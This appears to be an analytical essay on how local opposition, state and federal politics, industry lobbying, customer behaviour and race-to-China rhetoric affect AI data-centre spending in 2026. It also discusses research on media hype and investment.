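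A better test is whether companies have spent less than they planned. Amazon and Google raised their 2026 budgets during the year, and Microsoft made a small cut in October because of late deliveries. Local opposition may have contributed to delays elsewhere, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other causes. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports an estimate that 30% to 50% of the American data centres due to open in 2026 would open late or never, and lists shortages of power and grid equipment as causes alongside opposition.

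The best-documented cases are individual projects. Voters in Sunbury, Ohio, a city of fewer than 9,000 people, banned data centres larger than 25 megawatts, which blocked a $2 billion one that Amazon had planned. Amazon spends that much in three or four days at its 2026 rate. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later anyway (Fortune, 2026).

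Some opposition to data centres comes from concern about energy bills, which companies could easily afford to offset. Uptime Institute cites a Politico poll in which support for a local data centre would halve if it added $10 to monthly energy bills. Covering that increase for a million households would cost $120 million a year, less than 1% of the price of the Saline project. Compensation would do less to win over people who object to noise, water use or AI itself.

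Local limits on data centres may strengthen the fear of missing out. National Law Review reports early signs that data centres with permission and power are becoming more valuable, because new limits protect them from competition. State law often protects projects that already have approval. A company that expects more towns to refuse therefore has a reason to secure sites now, before its rivals do. If several companies do this, public opposition could bring spending forward while reducing what they can build later.

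State restrictions would be harder to avoid than local ones. Data Center Watch (2026) reports in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, began the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott paused new connections to the power grid during an energy audit, and Gina Hinojosa, who defeated him in November, had promised an immediate statewide moratorium. Slade and colleagues report that Texas has more than 400 data centres and overtook Virginia in data-centre growth in August. A long halt there would affect national capacity far more than a ban in Sunbury. Companies also have sites abroad. The Cato Institute mentions Google's plan for a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, though the plan isn't evidence that American opposition drove companies there.

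### National politics and the president's change of tone

Support for regulation has not produced a federal law that would slow AI development. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65%, including majorities of Republicans and Democrats, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

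The most ambitious proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, along with systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Congress has not passed it. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

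States have passed milder laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 averaged $1 million every two or three minutes. The law may change how developers test and document their models, but its fines are too small to affect how many data centres they build.

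Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Slade and colleagues, who work for More Perfect Union, a group that campaigns against the technology companies, count at least 47 successful congressional candidates who had supported a federal moratorium on data centres. Their count doesn't show that the candidates won because of this position. Boston 25 News reported that about 9 in 10 voters named the cost of living as a crucial or major factor. More than half of voters also considered AI data centres a major factor, according to exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The two issues overlap because many people blame data centres for higher electricity bills. The new members can now hold hearings and propose limits, though President Trump can veto any law they pass.

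Trump's language on AI changed during the autumn. In mid-September he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". He met technology leaders at the White House that month and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, The Pulse of NH reported. In October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Reuters reported in early November that he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

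Public opinion may have caused this change, since 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI and an election was approaching. But the heads of leading AI companies had also just called for a slowdown, and Trump was preparing to discuss AI with Xi Jinping. The timing fits all three explanations. The condition he attached is more informative than the change of tone, because he accepted guardrails only as long as they did not make the United States lose its lead. Concern could therefore influence policy only where it did not threaten that lead.

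Public concern has had even less visible effect on the armed forces. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that a slight majority of Americans opposed using AI to select military targets, while 36% supported it. An Economist poll by YouGov (2026) found that more respondents supported than opposed limits on the military's use of AI tools. Both polls date from March, when the Department of War barred Anthropic for insisting on such limits. Few voters choose a candidate based on the terms of a military software contract, so Hegseth risked little by ignoring public opinion.

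### What the industry spends on politics

AI companies and their owners have spent heavily to keep regulation light. Birnbaum reports that the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying against strict rules. Groups for and against AI regulation together spent about $60 million in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, according to the EIN Presswire press release *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the 2026 U.S. Elections* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, announced in February a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

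Elon Musk spent $474 million on the midterms, the most any individual has spent in one election cycle, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Much of that may have had little to do with AI, since the money went to Republicans and conservative groups as well as to candidates who favoured AI. The sum is also small by the industry's standards, as the five hyperscalers will spend that much on capital expenditure every six hours in 2026.

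Political spending can therefore be a good investment even if it rarely works. Suppose a federal law would cost the five companies 1% of their 2026 capital expenditure, or about $7.5 billion. A $100 million campaign would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of that law by about 1.3 percentage points. A company with no rivals would have the same incentive, so lobbying is poor evidence of fear of missing out.

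Political spending had little effect where voters could decide directly. Technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to a group that opposes data centres, and lost nearly every vote. Musk spent $224 million in Texas, and both of his preferred candidates lost. His money may have had more effect in Congress, where politicians have to weigh AI against many other issues, but nobody can tell how many laws would have passed without it.

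### Customers, employees and shareholders

Worried customers could slow the boom by buying less, but they have mostly kept using AI. In a Fox News poll, 63% of American voters were extremely or very worried about AI, yet the share who used it at least monthly had risen six points in the second half of 2025, to 48%. In the October poll reported by The Pulse of NH, 57% thought AI was bad for society but only 49% thought it was bad for them personally, which helps explain why people keep using it. Someone who thinks everyone would be better off with less AI may still lose out by being the only one to give it up.

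When customers protest, they can move to a competitor. After OpenAI made its agreement with the Pentagon in late February 2026, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day, TechCrunch reported, citing the research firm Sensor Tower. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart. Because some customers moved from one developer to another, the protest probably did little to reduce demand for computing. Both companies may also have learned that a reputation for caution can win customers.

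Employees have changed particular contracts. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on Maven, a Pentagon project, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract end and promised not to build AI for weapons. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, including Palantir, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025. In 2026 some employees resigned over a military contract, but Google kept it.

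Shareholders have objected more often to the cost of AI than to its dangers. AI shares fell after Dario Amodei called for slower development, which shows that shareholders take a possible slowdown seriously, but as a threat to profits. Slade and colleagues report that on the morning after the midterms, shares in Musk's SpaceX and Tesla fell 4% and 5%, while the wider stock market rose. Investors may have feared restrictions on data centres, or expected Musk to lose influence in Washington. Either way, they did not treat the election as a serious threat to American companies in general.

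### Where race language comes from

Journalists, officials and executives often describe AI development as a race that somebody will win. The best-known early warning about this language is *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. They argued that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it would make governments suspicious of each other and less willing to cooperate. If such talk started a real race, developers would have less time for safety. They proposed describing AI as a shared project that could benefit every country.

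Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave reasons to expect these effects but didn't measure them. *Mainframes* (2020), by Andrew Imbrie, James Dunham and colleagues, tested part of the premise using more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019. The number of articles that described AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell. Its data end three years before ChatGPT's release, and it did not test whether such descriptions influenced budgets.

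In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, and warned that Americans could create the race they feared by acting as if it had already begun. Chinese procurement records partly support him, since the military's requests for modest language models are hard to reconcile with an all-out race to the frontier. But the United States and China do compete over chips, weapons and commercial models, and some race language describes that competition, so counting how often newspapers use the word "race" cannot show whether journalists are inventing a contest or reporting one.

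Much of the language about competition with China comes from people who gain from it. In April 2018 a photographer captured the notes that Mark Zuckerberg had brought to a Senate hearing. If asked about breaking up Facebook, he was to say that it would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025 OpenAI cited the threat of Chinese AI in proposals to the White House that included relief from state laws and permission to train models on copyrighted material. Four months later the White House published its AI policy, titled *Winning the Race*. This sequence doesn't prove that companies persuaded the government, because officials had worried about China for years and companies had good reason to use arguments that officials already accepted.

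*Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, made one of the most influential cases for an AI race with China. It predicted superintelligence by the end of the decade and argued that the United States had to build it first. Aschenbrenner then started an investment fund that bets on AI, which had more than $1.5 billion within about a year. The essay helped him attract investors, but his forecasts of progress may have persuaded them more than his argument about China.

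Journalists sometimes introduce the theme of rivalry themselves, as Mint did when it attributed Meta's share sale to competition with OpenAI and Anthropic. More often they rely on companies for their stories. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 articles from six British news outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018). Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. If British coverage was typical, AI headlines and AI spending could rise together because companies that spend more also announce more.

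Experiments offer better evidence of how race language affects its audience. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, Americans became more supportive of autonomous weapons after learning that other countries were developing them, but no less supportive of international limits. That result supports only half of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed thousands of American state legislators about AI policy. The legislators were about as likely to follow up on a story as on expert information. Opening a link doesn't show that a legislator would vote for a budget, however, and no comparable experiment has tested generals or the boards of technology companies.

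### Whether hype moves money

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed 30 years of *New York Times* articles for *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They found that coverage of AI had grown sharply since 2009 and had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although fears of losing control of AI had also become more common. Despite this optimistic coverage, Americans were more worried than excited about AI by 2021.

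Media coverage seems to explain little of the rise in internet shares during the dotcom boom. *The Role of the Media in the Internet IPO Bubble* (2009), by Utpal Bhattacharya, Neal Galpin and colleagues, classified 171,488 news items about 458 internet companies and 458 similar companies in other industries. Between January 1997 and the peak in March 2000, the internet shares gained 1,646 percentage points more than the others, and the difference in news coverage explained only 2.9 points of that. Coverage of the internet companies was more positive while their shares rose and more negative while they fell, but journalists seem mostly to have been following prices rather than driving them. The study looked at news about particular companies, so it could have missed a general excitement about the internet that lifted all of their shares.

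That excitement could raise share prices sharply. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied companies that adopted an internet-style name in 1998 and 1999. Their shares gained about 74% more than expected in the ten days around the announcement, whether or not the companies did much business online. Most were small, however, and excitement may have much less effect on the share price of a company as large as Microsoft.

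It is usually hard to tell whether news coverage moves investors or merely reports the events that do. Joseph Engelberg and Christopher Parsons separated the two in *The Causal Impact of Media in Financial Markets* (2011) by comparing investors in different American cities who could all learn of the same company results, but whose local newspapers did not all report them. Local coverage raised trading by 8% to nearly 50%, and the effect weakened when bad weather was likely to have delayed the newspapers. Coverage can therefore cause people to trade, although more trading does not necessarily mean higher prices.

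The closest equivalent in the AI boom came in January 2025. In late December, DeepSeek had published a low estimate of what it cost to train one of its models, and on 20 January it released a stronger one. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, a loss of almost $600 billion in market value, after a weekend in which DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in the United States and the story filled the news. The cost estimate had been public for a month, so both the information and the attention it received probably contributed to the fall.

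The DeepSeek news shook the market for a day, but it did not convince the hyperscalers that they needed fewer chips. Within two weeks, Alphabet and Amazon announced much larger budgets for 2025, of about $75 billion and $100 billion, and they went on to spend even more. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, so the news also gave politicians another reason to support the spending that investors had come to doubt.

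### When warnings work as advertising

Coverage of AI's dangers can also make the technology look more powerful, and so more worth owning. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), the historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and presents them as threats. For example, a warning that AI could take over a whole profession repeats the sales pitch of a company that hopes to automate that work.

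In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it, and newspapers reported that it was too dangerous to release. Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI five months later. The publicity may have helped attract the investment, but Kevin Scott's email to Satya Nadella that June suggests that Google's progress mattered more.

AI companies lost value in September 2026 when Amodei described the danger of AI and called for slower development. This counts against the idea that every warning is good advertising, though investors could have been reacting only to the call for slower development. Two months later, investors paid more for Anthropic's shares than the company had first asked, after reading a prospectus with 93 pages of risks. They may have taken the warnings as a sign of how powerful the technology was, or ignored them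 and looked at the revenue. Researchers could test these explanations by showing investors the same company accounts with and without the warnings and asking what they would pay for the shares.
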